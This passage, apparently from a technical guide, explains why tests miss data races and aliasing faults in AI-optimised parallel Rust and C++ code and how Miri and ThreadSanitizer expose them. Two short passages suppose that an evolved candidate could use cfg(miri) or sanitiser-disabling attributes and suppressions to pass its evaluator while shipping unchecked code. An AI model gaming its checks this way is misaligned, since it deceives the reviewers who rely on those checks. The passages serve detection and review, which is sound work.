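Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with two Intel Xeon processors, which use the x86 architecture. On x86, the earlier message-passing example can pass every test even if its store to `READY` is `Relaxed` instead of `Release`.

Testing on Arm makes the failure possible but not necessarily common, so the arithmetic of rare failures applies again.

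A random scheduler alone cannot expose this bug, because it runs one step of one thread at a time, and no such order lets B see the flag set while `DATA` is still 0. Gao (2022) explains in *Probabilistic Testing for Weak Memory Concurrency* that this is why the guarantee of probabilistic concurrency testing does not extend to these behaviours. Li and colleagues similarly say that their tool can reproduce every concurrency bug only if the program has no data races or other sources of randomness, and they expect developers to remove races with other tools. To find a missing `Release`, a reviewer needs a tool that models reordering.

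Tests can also miss a bug because the test machine lacks the hardware needed to trigger it. Gong and colleagues found that 45% of the kernel bugs in their study could not occur in the virtual machines used by Syzbot, the leading automated testing service for Linux. Kernel concurrency bugs also survived for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for kernel bugs in general. The study doesn't show how much of that difference comes from the test machines.

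### Outputs that do not reveal the fault

A race can occur during a test without changing anything the test checks. In the independent-set program, for instance, an outdated 0 only makes a vertex wait for another round. A version with ordinary reads and overlapping phases would have a data race but could still give the right answer every time.

Many problems also have more than one right answer. For three vertices in a line, the middle vertex alone is a maximal independent set, and so are the two end vertices together. In the prompt that Yang and colleagues print, the task is to return any such set, so a checker that accepts all valid sets would pass a program even if a race had changed which one it returned. ParEVO's rule that five runs must agree can catch this if the answer changes between those runs, but it also rejects correct programs whose answers vary.

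Numerical tests have a similar weakness. Adding decimal numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so tests of parallel sums usually allow a small error. If a program adds ten million values of 1 and the test accepts an error of one part in a million, the program can lose ten updates and still pass.

Some faults damage data that the program uses only later. In *A Study of the Internal and External Effects of Concurrency Bugs*, Fonseca, Li and colleagues (2010) examined 80 concurrency bugs in the MySQL database and found that 15% silently corrupted internal data and might not affect users until much later. Nearly all of these bugs eventually produced wrong results rather than a crash, and most of those results were subtly wrong. The true share may be higher, because the study used reported bugs and users are less likely to notice and report silent corruption. A test that ends as soon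 as a function returns would miss such damage unless it inspected the data the function left behind.

A stricter check helps if the fault changes the result. A reviewer can check that the output exactly matches that of a sequential version, or test properties of the internal data, such as whether every parent in a union-find structure leads to a root. But these checks cannot reveal a race that leaves every value correct, such as the one Abdi and colleagues found in a C++ program whose tasks all write 1 to the same table entry.

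### Inputs that never cause a conflict

Some faults appear only with particular data. The earlier sorting loop, which writes to `out[offsets[i]]`, is safe only if all its offsets differ. If the tests always take their offsets from a correct sort, no conflict will occur, however many times they run and however the threads are scheduled. The function is still unsound if safe code can call it with a repeated offset.

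ParEVO's matching program has a similar fault. It reads out of range only if an edge refers to a vertex that doesn't exist. Valid graphs contain no such edge, so even one with ten million vertices won't trigger the read.

Larger inputs help tests expose conflicts that arise by chance. Suppose a program updates randomly chosen entries in a table of ten million. With 1,000 updates, the chance that any two hit the same entry is about 5%. With 10,000, it is over 99%. A test that deliberately uses the same position twice makes the conflict possible with only two updates.

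Even then, the two updates must overlap in time. Lu and colleagues stress that exposing a concurrency bug takes the right input and the right schedule. If 5% of random inputs contain a conflict and 1% of runs on those inputs fail, only one run in 2,000 fails. Burckhardt and colleagues assume someone has already supplied the right input, and call finding it an open problem.

Reviewers can therefore learn a lot by testing a few small, awkward inputs. For code that handles raw pointers, these should include repeated indices, empty arrays and ranges that touch or overlap. If the interface allows it, one test should pass the same memory as both input and output. Reviewers could also search for more such inputs automatically, as Zhou and colleagues did for evolved programs.

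### What line coverage leaves out

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute at least once. Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 programs sampled from their C++ training data and report that the tests for all of them reached 100% line coverage, "ensuring no parallel logic escaped verification". The sample does not include the evolved Rust programs. Line coverage helps find code that never ran, but it doesn't support the claim about parallel logic.

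The `add_one` function from the first section has a one-line body, so a test that calls it once, from one thread, reaches 100% coverage. This test cannot lose an update because there is no second thread. If a second thread is added, coverage stays at 100% whether the two threads overlap or run one after the other.

Coverage doesn't measure the other causes either. It is the same whether the compiler keeps a read in the loop or moves it out, and whether the code runs on x86 or Arm. A line counts as covered even if no test checks the value it computed. The line that writes to `out[offsets[i]]` is covered after one write, even if no other thread ever writes to the same element.

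A better measure would count which pairs of accesses in different threads the tests have exercised, and in which order. Burckhardt and colleagues did this for the work-stealing queue by marking 20 events in its two threads, which gave 168 possible pairs. Stress testing covered at most 20% of the pairs and no new ones after 8,192 runs, while the random scheduler eventually covered them all. *REINS* (2026) describes ConCovUp, a system in which AI agents write multithreaded tests to cover more pairs of conflicting accesses. High coverage of this kind still doesn't prove that the code is correct, since a bug may depend on three or more accesses, or on a reordering by the compiler.

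### What stress testing does catch

ParEVO's evaluator sensibly uses very large inputs. Starting a thread takes time, so in a tiny test the first thread may finish before the second begins. Larger inputs keep the threads running side by side, which gives a bad schedule many more chances to occur.

Suppose each vertex has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a visible error. A run on 1,000 vertices fails about once in 1,000 attempts. A run on ten million vertices produces ten errors on average, so a single run would almost certainly expose the race. But if the chance is one in a billion per vertex, a run on ten million fails only about 1% of the time, and all five runs in a test would pass about 95% of the time.

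Running more threads also helps expose the bug. Lu and colleagues explain that a heavy load makes threads compete for resources and makes the processor switch between them more often. Even when a bug involves only two threads, those two are then more likely to run in the wrong order. Burckhardt and colleagues saw a similar effect with their random scheduler, which found the bug in the work-stealing queue more often as they added threads, although the guaranteed minimum chance of finding it fell.

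Varying the number of threads can expose mistakes that a single setting hides. *From Prompts to Performance* (Bantel, Strack and colleagues, 2026) tested parallel C++ code written by three language models on up to 128 threads. Some programs failed on 24, 48 or 96 cores, which are not powers of two. The study doesn't give the cause, but code that assumes the work divides evenly among the threads could fail this way. Bantel and colleagues also found programs that shared arrays between threads incorrectly, which often led to crashes or silently corrupted data.

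Yang and colleagues used 32 threads for most of their experiments. A reviewer could easily add runs with 1, 2, 3 and 24 threads, and with more threads than the machine has cores. These runs would catch many races that visibly change the result, as well as mistakes in dividing up the work. They would also filter out the worst candidates before the reviewer runs slower tools on the rest.

| Why the test passes | What repeating it does | What could expose the fault |
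|---|---|---|
| The bad schedule is rare | Raises the chance of a failure, often slowly | A tool that controls the schedule; for data races, a race detector |
| The compiler happened to produce the intended instructions | Nothing while the build stays the same | A tool that checks the language's rules, such as Miri; sometimes another compiler version or optimisation level |
| The processor does not perform the harmful reordering | Nothing on that kind of processor | A tool that models reordering; sometimes many runs on Arm |
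| The output check accepts the result | Nothing if the effect always stays within what the check accepts | A race detector; exact comparison with a sequential version; checks on internal data |
| The inputs never cause a conflict | Nothing with the same inputs | Repeated indices, overlapping ranges and malformed data, preferably run under a checking tool |

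## Checking aliasing and races with the Miri interpreter

Miri runs a Rust program one step at a time, without compiling it to machine code, and checks each step against the language's rules. It can therefore report a fault even when the output is correct. Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026), in *Miri*, describe it as the first tool that can find all "de facto" undefined behaviour in deterministic Rust programs. Rust has no final list of undefined behaviour, so "de facto" means whatever today's compiler treats as undefined. Parallel programs are not deterministic, so the claim covers only the schedules that Miri runs.

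### What Miri records

The Rust compiler translates source code into a simpler intermediate form, MIR, and later into machine code. Miri interprets the MIR with MIR optimisations turned off, because an optimisation might remove the faulty operation. This avoids a problem with ordinary tests, whose results may depend on the instructions the compiler produced.

As the program runs, Miri keeps records that a compiled program does not have:

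| Miri keeps, for each | Information | Faults this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Block of memory | Address, size, alignment, whether the program may write to it | Accesses outside the block or after the program has freed it |
| Byte | Value or "uninitialised", provenance if it is part of a pointer, recent reads and writes by each thread | Use of uninitialised data, data races |
| Pointer | Address, the block it belongs to, its tag in the aliasing model | Access to the wrong block, aliasing violations |

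Jung and colleagues test the provenance check on a program with two one-byte variables, `x` and `y`. The program takes a pointer to `y`, shifts it to the address of `x`, and writes through it. Miri stops at the write and reports that the pointer belongs to the memory of `y`.

### Reading an aliasing report

Miri applies Stacked Borrows by default. It stops the earlier function `write_both` at the write through the raw pointer `p`, because that write would invalidate the reference `x` before the function returns. It stops at the same write under Tree Borrows.

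Jung (2025), in *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)*, prints the report for a similar error. In the program, a raw pointer comes from an exclusive reference, the program makes a new exclusive reference from the old one, and it then writes through the raw pointer. Miri's message is that the pointer's tag "does not exist in the borrow stack for this location". The report points to three lines of source code:

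- the write that failed, with the range of bytes it would have changed
- the line that created the raw pointer
- the line that made it invalid, which here is the creation of the new exclusive reference

The program stops at the failed access, but the fault is often in the line that invalidated the pointer. In a parallel rewrite, that line may be in a different function. The repair might be to create the raw pointer after the new reference, or to avoid creating that reference.

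### Races, outdated values and seeds

Aliasing models place few restrictions on raw pointers by design, so Miri needs a separate check for data races. It uses vector clocks, which are lists with one counter per thread, to track which events in other threads happened before each thread's current step. When a thread reads a byte, Miri checks that the last write to it happened before the read. When a thread writes a byte, Miri checks that the last write and any earlier reads happened before the new write.

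Suppose two threads call the unsynchronised `add_one` function, and thread A happens to finish its addition before thread B begins. The counter ends at 2, which is correct. Miri still reports a data race, because no synchronisation orders A's write before B's read. The error message includes both threads and both lines of code. An ordinary test finds this bug only in a run that loses an update, but Miri needs only a run in which both threads access the counter.

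Miri can miss a race if something else in the run orders the accesses. Jung and colleagues test a program in which one thread writes a global variable and another reads it, and Miri finds the race in about 90% of executions. In the rest, the first thread finishes before the second starts, and the memory allocator happens to synchronise them.

In the earlier message-passing example, Miri can report the race caused by a `Relaxed` store to `READY` even on an x86 machine. If `DATA` is also atomic, there is no data race, and the fault appears only when B reads an outdated value. Miri simulates such reads by keeping earlier values of each atomic variable and, when a thread loads the variable, picking at random among the values the memory ordering still allows. The test must check the value to reveal the error. In one such program by Jung and colleagues, the check failed in about 25% of executions.

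Miri derives all its random choices from a number called a seed. Repeating a run with the same seed normally repeats the schedule, so a reviewer can reproduce a failure. Different seeds give different schedules, memory addresses and outdated values. The table uses the detection rates Jung and colleagues report and assumes the seeds are independent.

| Fault | Found with one seed | Found with 16 seeds | Found with 64 seeds |
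|---|---|---|---|
| Race on a global variable | About 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Outdated value after `Relaxed` stores | About 25% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Ordering bug in a standard library lock | About 5% | 56% | 96% |

Some legal outcomes never appear under any seed. Suppose one thread sets `x` to 1 and then `y` to 2, while another sets `y` to 1 and then `x` to 2. With `Release` or weaker stores, the language allows both variables to end at 1. Miri cannot produce this result, because it executes the stores in a single order and the last one always writes a 2.

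### Checking an optimised function

An AI optimiser's benchmark is a poor test to run in Miri, because its inputs are too large and its settings may leave only one worker thread. The following procedure uses options described in the tool's documentation, the Rust Project's *Miri*.

1. **Shrink the input.** Start with perhaps ten to a hundred elements, and include repeated indices and other awkward cases. Many parallel programs handle small inputs on a single thread, so the test may also need a lower threshold for splitting the work.
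2. **Use two or three threads.** By default, Miri tells the program that the machine has one processor. A library that starts one worker per processor may then start only one, and two tasks on the same worker can't race. The option `-Zmiri-num-cpus=2` changes the number that the program receives.
3. **Check the result.** Miri reports undefined behaviour by itself, but it doesn't know what the function should return. Comparing the output with a sequential version can reveal lost updates between atomic operations, which are not data races.
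4. **Run many seeds.** The option `-Zmiri-many-seeds` tries 64 seeds unless the user gives another range.
5. **Repeat with Tree Borrows.** Miri checks one aliasing model at a time.
6. **Turn on strict provenance.** With this option, Miri stops at any cast from an integer to a pointer.

For a test whose name contains `small_graph`, the commands could be:

```sh
rustup +nightly component add miri

# Stacked Borrows, the default
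MIRIFLAGS="-Zmiri-num-cpus=2 -Zmiri-many-seeds" \
  cargo +nightly miri test small_graph

# Tree Borrows
MIRIFLAGS="-Zmiri-num-cpus=2 -Zmiri-many-seeds -Zmiri-tree-borrows" \
  cargo +nightly miri test small_graph

# Strict provenance
MIRIFLAGS="-Zmiri-num-cpus=2 -Zmiri-strict-provenance" \
  cargo +nightly miri test small_graph
```

Very short functions may also need a higher preemption rate. At the end of each basic block (a stretch of code without branches), Miri has a 1% chance of switching to another thread. If a function executes 50 blocks, there is a 61% chance that Miri never interrupts it. Setting `-Zmiri-preemption-rate=0.1` lowers this to about 0.5%. Miri can usually detect a data race without interrupting the function, but a lost update occurs only if Miri switches threads between two atomic operations.

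Miri stops at the first undefined behaviour it finds, so one error can hide another. For example, the human-written minimum spanning forest program makes overlapping exclusive references and probably also has a data race. If Miri stops at the references, a reviewer can run it again with `-Zmiri-disable-stacked-borrows`, which turns off the aliasing check and lets the program continue to the race. This run is useful for diagnosis, but a program can pass it and still have aliasing errors.

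A rewrite that fails under both models has an aliasing fault that needs fixing, but the decision is harder if it fails only under Stacked Borrows. According to the documentation, Tree Borrows catches every aliasing violation that current compilers might exploit, but Rust's final rules will probably be stricter. Code that passes only Tree Borrows should therefore compile correctly today, but it might have undefined behaviour under the final rules. It is reasonable to require code that people will maintain for years to pass both models, particularly when the repair is as small as moving the line that creates a pointer.

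### Why integer casts weaken the check

Several of the published graph programs, including ParEVO's minimum spanning forest rewrite, cast a pointer to an integer and cast it back inside each thread. When a program casts a pointer to an integer, Miri marks the pointer's memory block as exposed. When the program casts an integer to a pointer, Miri prints a warning and gives the new pointer "wildcard" provenance, meaning it could belong to any exposed block. An access through this pointer passes the basic memory check if an exposed block is at that address.

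Suppose a rewrite passes the addresses of two arrays, `input` and `out`, to its threads as integers, and a wrong index makes a thread write past the end of `out` into `input`. Miri would report an out-of-bounds access if the thread used an ordinary pointer made from `out`, but it may accept the write through a wildcard pointer, because `input` is exposed too.

The aliasing check also gets weaker. Miri can't determine which of several exposed pointers a wildcard pointer came from, so it may accept an access that the original pointer had no permission to make. Tree Borrows did not support wildcard pointers until recently, but Jung reports that Miri now handles them and catches some of the bugs involving them.

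The race check doesn't depend on provenance, because Miri stores the history of reads and writes with each byte. Miri still reports a data race when two threads write to the same element through wildcard pointers. A clean run of code with these casts is therefore better evidence about races than about bounds or aliasing.

A reviewer can usually restore the full check by passing the pointer itself to the threads, inside a small wrapper type like the earlier `Counter`. The wrapper needs the same unsafe declaration that it is safe to share, which the reviewer must justify. Running the test under strict provenance then confirms that no cast from an integer to a pointer remains on the path it executed. The run may also stop in a library that uses such casts, in which case the error is not evidence for or against the rewrite. The `-Zmiri-permissive-provenance` flag only silences the warning, so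 a test script that includes it deserves a closer look.

### What Miri has found, and its cost

Jung and colleagues ran Miri on the tests of 100,778 widely downloaded Rust libraries. After they removed libraries that had no tests or did not build, 59,136 remained.

| Result | Share of libraries |
|---|---|
| All tests succeeded | 51.8% |
| Unsupported operation | 21.7% |
| Undefined behaviour | 7.8% |
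| Documentation examples did not build | 7.8% |
| At least one timeout | 5.9% |
| Other failures | 4.9% |

Of the roughly 1.57 million individual tests, 70.3% passed and 7.2% timed out. Not all of the 4,595 libraries with undefined behaviour are known to malfunction in practice. Some probably violate only Stacked Borrows, whose rules Rust has not officially adopted.

Other results give good reason to trust Miri's error reports. An earlier study compared Miri with compiled code on automatically generated programs and found many compiler bugs but none in Miri. Jung and colleagues say the reports they receive of apparently impossible results almost always come from a programmer's misunderstanding. When Miri reports a data race or an access outside an array, a reviewer should assume the fault is real.

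Miri's documentation lists dozens of bugs it has found, including data races in `thread::scope`, the standard library's tool for starting and joining threads, and in the `arc-swap` and `oneshot` libraries. One bug in `rand`, Rust's most common random number library, came from the same reasoning as the defence of benign races. The programmers wrote careful code for most processors but used a misaligned read on x86, with a comment that x86 allows it. Rust forbids misaligned reads on every processor, so the compiler can assume they never happen. Miri now runs automatically on new changes to the standard library and many popular libraries, which stops similar bugs before release.

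These checks make programs very slow. Jung and colleagues timed a program that fills an array and adds 1 to each element. Miri took about 3,000 times as long as native code for 50,000 elements and about 7,000 times as long for 400,000. The native code was unoptimised, so the slowdown relative to an optimised build is larger.

ParEVO's matching program takes an estimated 4.1 seconds on one thread, which is the relevant figure because Miri also interprets all the program's threads on one. With a 7,000-fold slowdown, a single seed would take about 8 hours, and 64 seeds 21 days of processor time. Miri is too slow to check every candidate in an optimiser's search on inputs of this size. Running a few small tests on each round's best candidate would be more practical.

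### What a clean run leaves unchecked

Miri checks only the code that a test executes, on that test's inputs. It would report the out-of-range read in ParEVO's matching rewrite if a test included a malformed edge, but would miss it on valid graphs even when run with a thousand seeds. The documentation therefore warns that Miri cannot prove that code is sound.

Miri also cannot interpret code it doesn't have in Rust's intermediate form. It includes replacements for many operating system functions, but calls to other C libraries usually stop the program with an "unsupported operation" error. An experimental option runs a compiled C library directly, but Miri cannot check for undefined behaviour inside the library, and it loses track of initialisation and provenance in memory shared with it.

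Fast numerical code often uses inline assembly, which Miri largely can't run, or SIMD instructions, which process several values at once. Miri supports the common Intel SIMD instructions up to AVX2, but only a few from the newer AVX-512 set. If a program has a simpler version for older processors, the reviewer can test that version, but the result doesn't cover the faster code that users will run.

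A program can also be written to behave differently under Miri. The compiler sets a flag called `miri` when it prepares code for the interpreter, and programmers use it to shrink inputs or skip unsupported tests. Code can use the same flag to run a safe algorithm under Miri and a raw-pointer version everywhere else. If an AI optimiser's evaluator includes Miri, a candidate with this split could pass without losing any speed in normal runs. Reviewers should search the rewrite for `cfg(miri)` and `cfg!(miri)` before relying on a clean run.

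### CapsLock, BorrowSanitizer and model checking

CapsLock, built by Yu and colleagues, checks similar aliasing rules in machine code, regardless of the source language. It extends a processor design in which each pointer carries the bounds and permissions of the memory it may access. When a program uses one pointer, the processor cancels any others that conflict with that use. In `write_both`, the write through `p` would cancel `x`, and the later read through `x` would cause an error.

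A modified Rust compiler and memory allocator signal to the processor when one pointer comes from another. C libraries and assembly code need no changes. No such processor exists yet, so Yu and colleagues tested the design in an emulator, where it passed 99.7% of the tests in the 100 most popular Rust libraries. They then ran the ordinary tests of other libraries that Miri couldn't handle because of foreign functions or inline assembly, and found eight previously unknown violations. The maintainers have fixed several of them.

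The emulator ran more than twice as fast as Miri on average, which is still far slower than native code if Miri slows code down by a factor of thousands. CapsLock also only approximates Rust's rules, and because it works on machine code, it can't report an access that the compiler has removed. CapsLock's results are most relevant to a rewrite that shares memory with a C library, which Miri may not be able to run at all.

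BorrowSanitizer is intended to make such checks available on ordinary processors. The compiler adds instructions that record each pointer's provenance and check it before memory accesses, in C and C++ code as well as Rust. BorrowSanitizer checks for Tree Borrows violations, accesses outside a block and uses of freed memory, so a reviewer would still need a separate tool for data races. The Rust project accepted BorrowSanitizer as a goal for 2026. It is meant to match Miri's aliasing checks and run faster.

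The tool was still a prototype early in the year. In January, its developers listed support for atomic memory accesses among the main missing features, a serious gap for parallel code. By February, it gave detailed error messages but was only somewhat faster than Miri in the one test case they described, according to updates published by the Rust Project. They planned to let programmers turn it on with a single compiler option. The description of a September talk at RustConf (2026) still referred to the tool as one they "are creating". A reviewer can't yet treat it as a replacement for Miri.

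Another project aims to remove Miri's dependence on random schedules by combining it with GenMC, a model checker that explores all the behaviours of a concurrent program instead of sampling them. The combination could check every possible execution of a small test for undefined behaviour, as long as the program has no unbounded loops, so a thread that waits for a flag would need a limit on how often it tries. In December 2025, Jung called the combination "highly experimental" and slow, and it required a custom build of Miri. At the end of August 2026, Miri's source code included a component for GenMC, but the documentation described no option to turn it on.

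## Checking compiled programs with race detectors and sanitisers

Miri is too slow for the inputs on which an AI optimiser times its candidates. A sanitiser instead adds checks to the compiled program, which still runs as machine code on many threads. ThreadSanitizer, the main sanitiser for data races, works with C++ and Rust. It typically makes a program 5 to 15 times slower, according to LLVM's manual page, *ThreadSanitizer*. ParEVO's matching program takes about 0.19 seconds on 32 threads, so a checked run might take 1 to 3 seconds, compared with an estimated 8 hours in Miri.

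### How ThreadSanitizer detects a race

The compiler inserts a call to a library at each read or write of memory that several threads might share. The library records, in separate memory, which thread made the access, when, and whether it was a read or a write. It also tracks synchronisation, such as atomic operations, locks, and starting or joining a thread. When two threads make conflicting accesses, the library checks whether synchronisation forces one to happen before the other, and reports a race if it doesn't.

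Like Miri, it measures "when" with vector clocks. Each thread's clock has one counter per thread. A thread's own counter marks its current position. Its other counters show how much of the other threads' work synchronisation has ordered before that position. The library follows four rules:

- When a thread accesses memory, the library records the thread and the value of its own counter.
- When a thread unlocks a mutex, the library copies the thread's clock to the mutex and then adds 1 to the thread's own counter.
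- When a thread locks a mutex, the library raises each counter in the thread's clock to the mutex's value, if that is higher.
- An access that thread A made at time t happened before thread B's current step if B's counter for A is at least t.

Starting a thread, joining one, and pairing a release store with an acquire load all pass clocks on in a similar way.

Suppose threads A and B each add 1 to a shared counter while holding a lock, and A goes first. The clocks below list A's entry and then B's, leaving out the main thread.

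| Step | A's clock | B's clock | Lock's clock | Latest recorded access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both threads start | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | None |
| A locks | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | None |
| A adds 1 | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | A at time 1 |
| A unlocks | [2, 0] | [0, 1] | [1, 0] | A at time 1 |
| B locks | [2, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] | A at time 1 |
| B adds 1 | [2, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] | B at time 1 |

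When B accesses the counter, the library finds A's write at time 1. B's counter for A is also 1, so the write happened before B's access and there is no race.

Without the lock, nothing passes A's clock to B:

| Step | A's clock | B's clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both threads start | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | |
| A adds 1 | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | The library records A at time 1 |
| B adds 1 | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | Race: B's counter for A is 0, which is less than 1 |

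Thread A finished before thread B began, so the shared counter correctly ended at 2. ThreadSanitizer still reports the race because it checks whether synchronisation orders the threads' accesses to the counter, not whether the final value is correct.

The same method can expose a missing `Release` on an x86 machine. In the earlier message-passing example, a `Relaxed` store to `READY` doesn't pass on A's clock, so B's read of `DATA` counts as a race even if B gets 42. LLVM's `force_seq_cst_atomics=1` option treats every atomic operation as having the strongest ordering. If a report disappears when this option is on, an ordering is probably too weak. If `DATA` is atomic too, the only symptom is an outdated value, which ThreadSanitizer, unlike Miri, does not simulate.

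### What a clean run can miss

ThreadSanitizer checks only the accesses that the program makes in a particular run. It may also miss a race between accesses that did occur, if unrelated synchronisation happened to order them. In this example, a lock protects a log but not the variable `TOTAL`:

```rust
// Thread A
unsafe { TOTAL += 1 };
LOG.lock().unwrap().push("A finished");

// Thread B
LOG.lock().unwrap().push("B started");
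unsafe { TOTAL += 1 };
```

If A gets the lock first, it changes `TOTAL` at time 1 and leaves the clock [1, 0] on the lock. B then locks the log, its clock becomes [1, 1], and its access to `TOTAL` appears to come after A's change. If B gets the lock first, its counter for A stays at 0 and ThreadSanitizer reports the race. A shared log or task queue can therefore hide races in some runs, and so can a print statement added for debugging.

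LLVM gained an optional remedy in February 2026, when Vyukov (2026) merged *Introduce Adaptive Delay Scheduling to TSAN*. The feature inserts small random delays where threads synchronise. In the example, a delay before A takes the lock would give B time to get it first. By default, the feature samples one in 10 lock operations, one in 100 acquire, release or `SeqCst` atomic operations, and one in 10,000 `Relaxed` ones. It is off unless the user sets `enable_adaptive_delay=1`, and older versions of the library lack it. The delays make unusual orders more likely but, unlike the random scheduler of Burckhardt and colleagues, do not guarantee a minimum chance of finding a bug.

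Thread pools can also hide races. ThreadSanitizer tracks ordering between threads, not tasks, so if two conflicting Rayon tasks run on the same worker, it treats them as ordered and misses the race. A reviewer should therefore use several workers and enough data to keep them all busy. The small inputs that suit Miri may be processed entirely by the first worker.

ThreadSanitizer can also miss races because of how it works. It keeps a record of only a few recent accesses for each eight bytes of memory, so it can lose the record of an older access before a conflicting one occurs. In addition, the compiler adds the checks after much of its optimisation, so any access it has already removed gets no check.

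These gaps make strong claims about sanitisers hard to accept. *Small Language Models as Compiler Experts* (Devadiga, 2025) describes a system that adds parallelism to C and C++ programs. It states that sanitiser-based validation detects every incorrect change, but it doesn't name the sanitisers, and no tool that checks only the runs it is used on could guarantee this.

### Running it on Rust and C++

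Rust's standard library contains much of the synchronisation that programs use, so it needs the added checks too. For Linux on x86, the Rust project now supplies a version of the library with the checks built in. Rust's *x86_64-unknown-linux-gnutsan* describes the compilation target that uses it, which turns ThreadSanitizer on by default and needs no experimental compiler features. With Cargo, the commands could be:

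```sh
rustup target add x86_64-unknown-linux-gnutsan

CARGO_PROFILE_RELEASE_DEBUG=true \
  cargo test --release --target x86_64-unknown-linux-gnutsan
```

The first setting keeps the line numbers that make reports readable. `--release` tests an optimised build, which also runs faster.

On other supported systems (64-bit Arm Linux, macOS, and FreeBSD on x86), the user has to rebuild the standard library with a nightly compiler. Rust's *sanitizer*, a chapter on unstable compiler features, gives the options:

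```sh
rustup +nightly component add rust-src

RUSTFLAGS=-Zsanitizer=thread RUSTDOCFLAGS=-Zsanitizer=thread \
  cargo +nightly test --release -Zbuild-std \
  --target aarch64-unknown-linux-gnu
```

Cargo needs the `--target` option even when building for the same machine, because without it Cargo also applies the flags to build scripts. The Rust project accepted full support for ThreadSanitizer in the stable compiler as a goal for 2026. Rust's *Stabilize MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer Support* justifies the goal by noting that unsafe and foreign code lack safe Rust's guarantees.

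For C++, one option to the Clang compiler is enough:

```sh
clang++ -fsanitize=thread -O1 -g rewrite.cpp -o rewrite
./rewrite
```

LLVM recommends `-O1` or higher for reasonable speed and `-g` for file names and line numbers. If a Rust program calls C or C++ code, that code needs `-fsanitize=thread` as well.

A ThreadSanitizer report lists both conflicting accesses, with the thread, line and size of each, and the variable's name where possible. The program normally continues after a report, so one run can reveal several races. It then exits with status 66, which an AI optimiser's evaluator could treat as a failed test. Running time should be acceptable for many programs, but memory may be the tighter limit. Programs typically use 5 to 10 times as much memory under ThreadSanitizer, so one that normally needs 8 GB could need 40 to 80 GB. Yang and colleagues' test machine had 512 GB.

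If the evaluator uses ThreadSanitizer, a candidate program could switch off some of its checks. In C++, the attributes `no_sanitize("thread")` and `disable_sanitizer_instrumentation` remove checks from a function, and `__has_feature(thread_sanitizer)` lets a program run different code in the checked build. A program can also define `__tsan_default_suppressions` to hide chosen reports, or `__tsan_default_options` to change the tool's settings. A reviewer should search the candidate program for these names, and in Rust also for `cfg(sanitize`, before trusting a clean run.

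### False reports

ThreadSanitizer can report a false race if it misses the synchronisation between threads. Suppose a library compiled without ThreadSanitizer contains a lock based on atomic operations. Thread A writes a variable and unlocks, then thread B locks and reads the variable. The program is correct, but ThreadSanitizer doesn't record that A's unlock came before B's lock, so it reports a race. It can also miss real races because it doesn't record the library's reads and writes.

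This is why Rust programs need a specially built standard library. *Prebuilt sanitizer instrumented rust-std*, a proposal to supply such libraries, explains that some sanitisers find fewer bugs without one, but ThreadSanitizer produces false reports.

Memory fences also cause false reports. A fence orders the accesses around it without being attached to a particular variable, and fast code sometimes uses one to avoid repeated acquire loads:

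```rust
while !READY.load(Ordering::Relaxed) {}
fence(Ordering::Acquire);
let value = unsafe { DATA };
```

Reading `DATA` after a `Relaxed` load and an acquire fence is correct if the other thread publishes it with a release store. But according to Rust's documentation, ThreadSanitizer does not support fences or synchronisation written in inline assembly, so it reports a race on `DATA` anyway. A reviewer can check the report by temporarily replacing the `Relaxed` load with an `Acquire` load, or by testing the original code in Miri, which supports fences. If the report disappears when only the load changes, the fence probably caused it.

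Firefox's developers ran into this problem with `Arc`, Rust's type for sharing ownership of a value between threads. `Arc` used a fence when releasing the value. Mozilla hid the false reports with suppressions, rules that make the tool ignore reports mentioning certain functions. Rust's standard library now replaces the fence with an atomic load in ThreadSanitizer builds, but other libraries may still contain fences.

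Broad suppressions can hide real bugs, because a rule for `Arc` may match any report with an `Arc` function in its call history. In 2020, Mozilla's engineers started rebuilding the standard library with the checks and replaced their general Rust suppressions with much narrower ones. For this change, Mozilla's *TSan* lists one report that the engineers presumed was false and one real bug in third-party code.

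When ThreadSanitizer reports a race in a rewrite, the reviewer should first look for a fence, inline assembly or an unchecked library on the path between the two accesses. If there is none, the race is very likely real. Running the original program under ThreadSanitizer with the same libraries also helps, particularly if the original is in safe Rust. Reports that appear only in the rewrite deserve attention first, because those that appear in both versions may come from a library both versions use or be false alarms.

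### ParEVO's check of its training data

Yang and colleagues ran ThreadSanitizer on the 13,820 C++ programs they had collected to train ParEVO's models, and it produced about 150 reports of possible races or runtime errors. They inspected 50 of the reports by hand and found no genuine data races. They consider this consistent with the programs' use of ParlayLib's building blocks instead of explicit thread management.

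The result is good evidence that races were rare in this corpus, at least on the inputs that the unit tests used. About 100 reports remain uninspected, but probably few of them are real races. If 8 of the 150 reports had been real, a random sample of 50 would have missed all of them less than 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues don't say how they chose the 50, so this calculation may not apply exactly. Even 7 real races would affect only about 0.05% of the corpus.

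Yang and colleagues don't say whether they counted a race as genuine when every task writes the same value. Some C++ programmers accept such races. The paper also doesn't explain what caused the false reports. Fences are a plausible cause, because schedulers that move tasks between threads often use them.

The programs were also unusually safe examples of parallel code. Yang and colleagues print one that filters the even numbers from a sequence, using tasks that only read their input and return results. Several of the evolved Rust programs, by contrast, pass raw pointers into parallel loops. Yang and colleagues report no ThreadSanitizer run on the evolved Rust or C++ programs, so the clean result for the training data doesn't show whether they have data races.

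Running a race detector on the evolved Rust programs could confirm the probable data race in the union-find structure of ParEVO's minimum spanning forest rewrite. It would not report the overlapping exclusive references in the same function, because they are an aliasing fault.

### Why other sanitisers miss races and aliasing faults

AddressSanitizer checks whether the memory at an address is currently valid to use. It places forbidden zones around blocks of memory, marks freed blocks as forbidden, and records both in a map that uses one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. Before each access, the program checks the map and stops with an error if the address is forbidden.

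In the racing counter, both threads access a live integer, so every address is valid and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. Its map doesn't record which thread used the memory or how the threads synchronised. If a race leads one thread to use memory that another has freed, AddressSanitizer can report that access, but only in a run where it happens.

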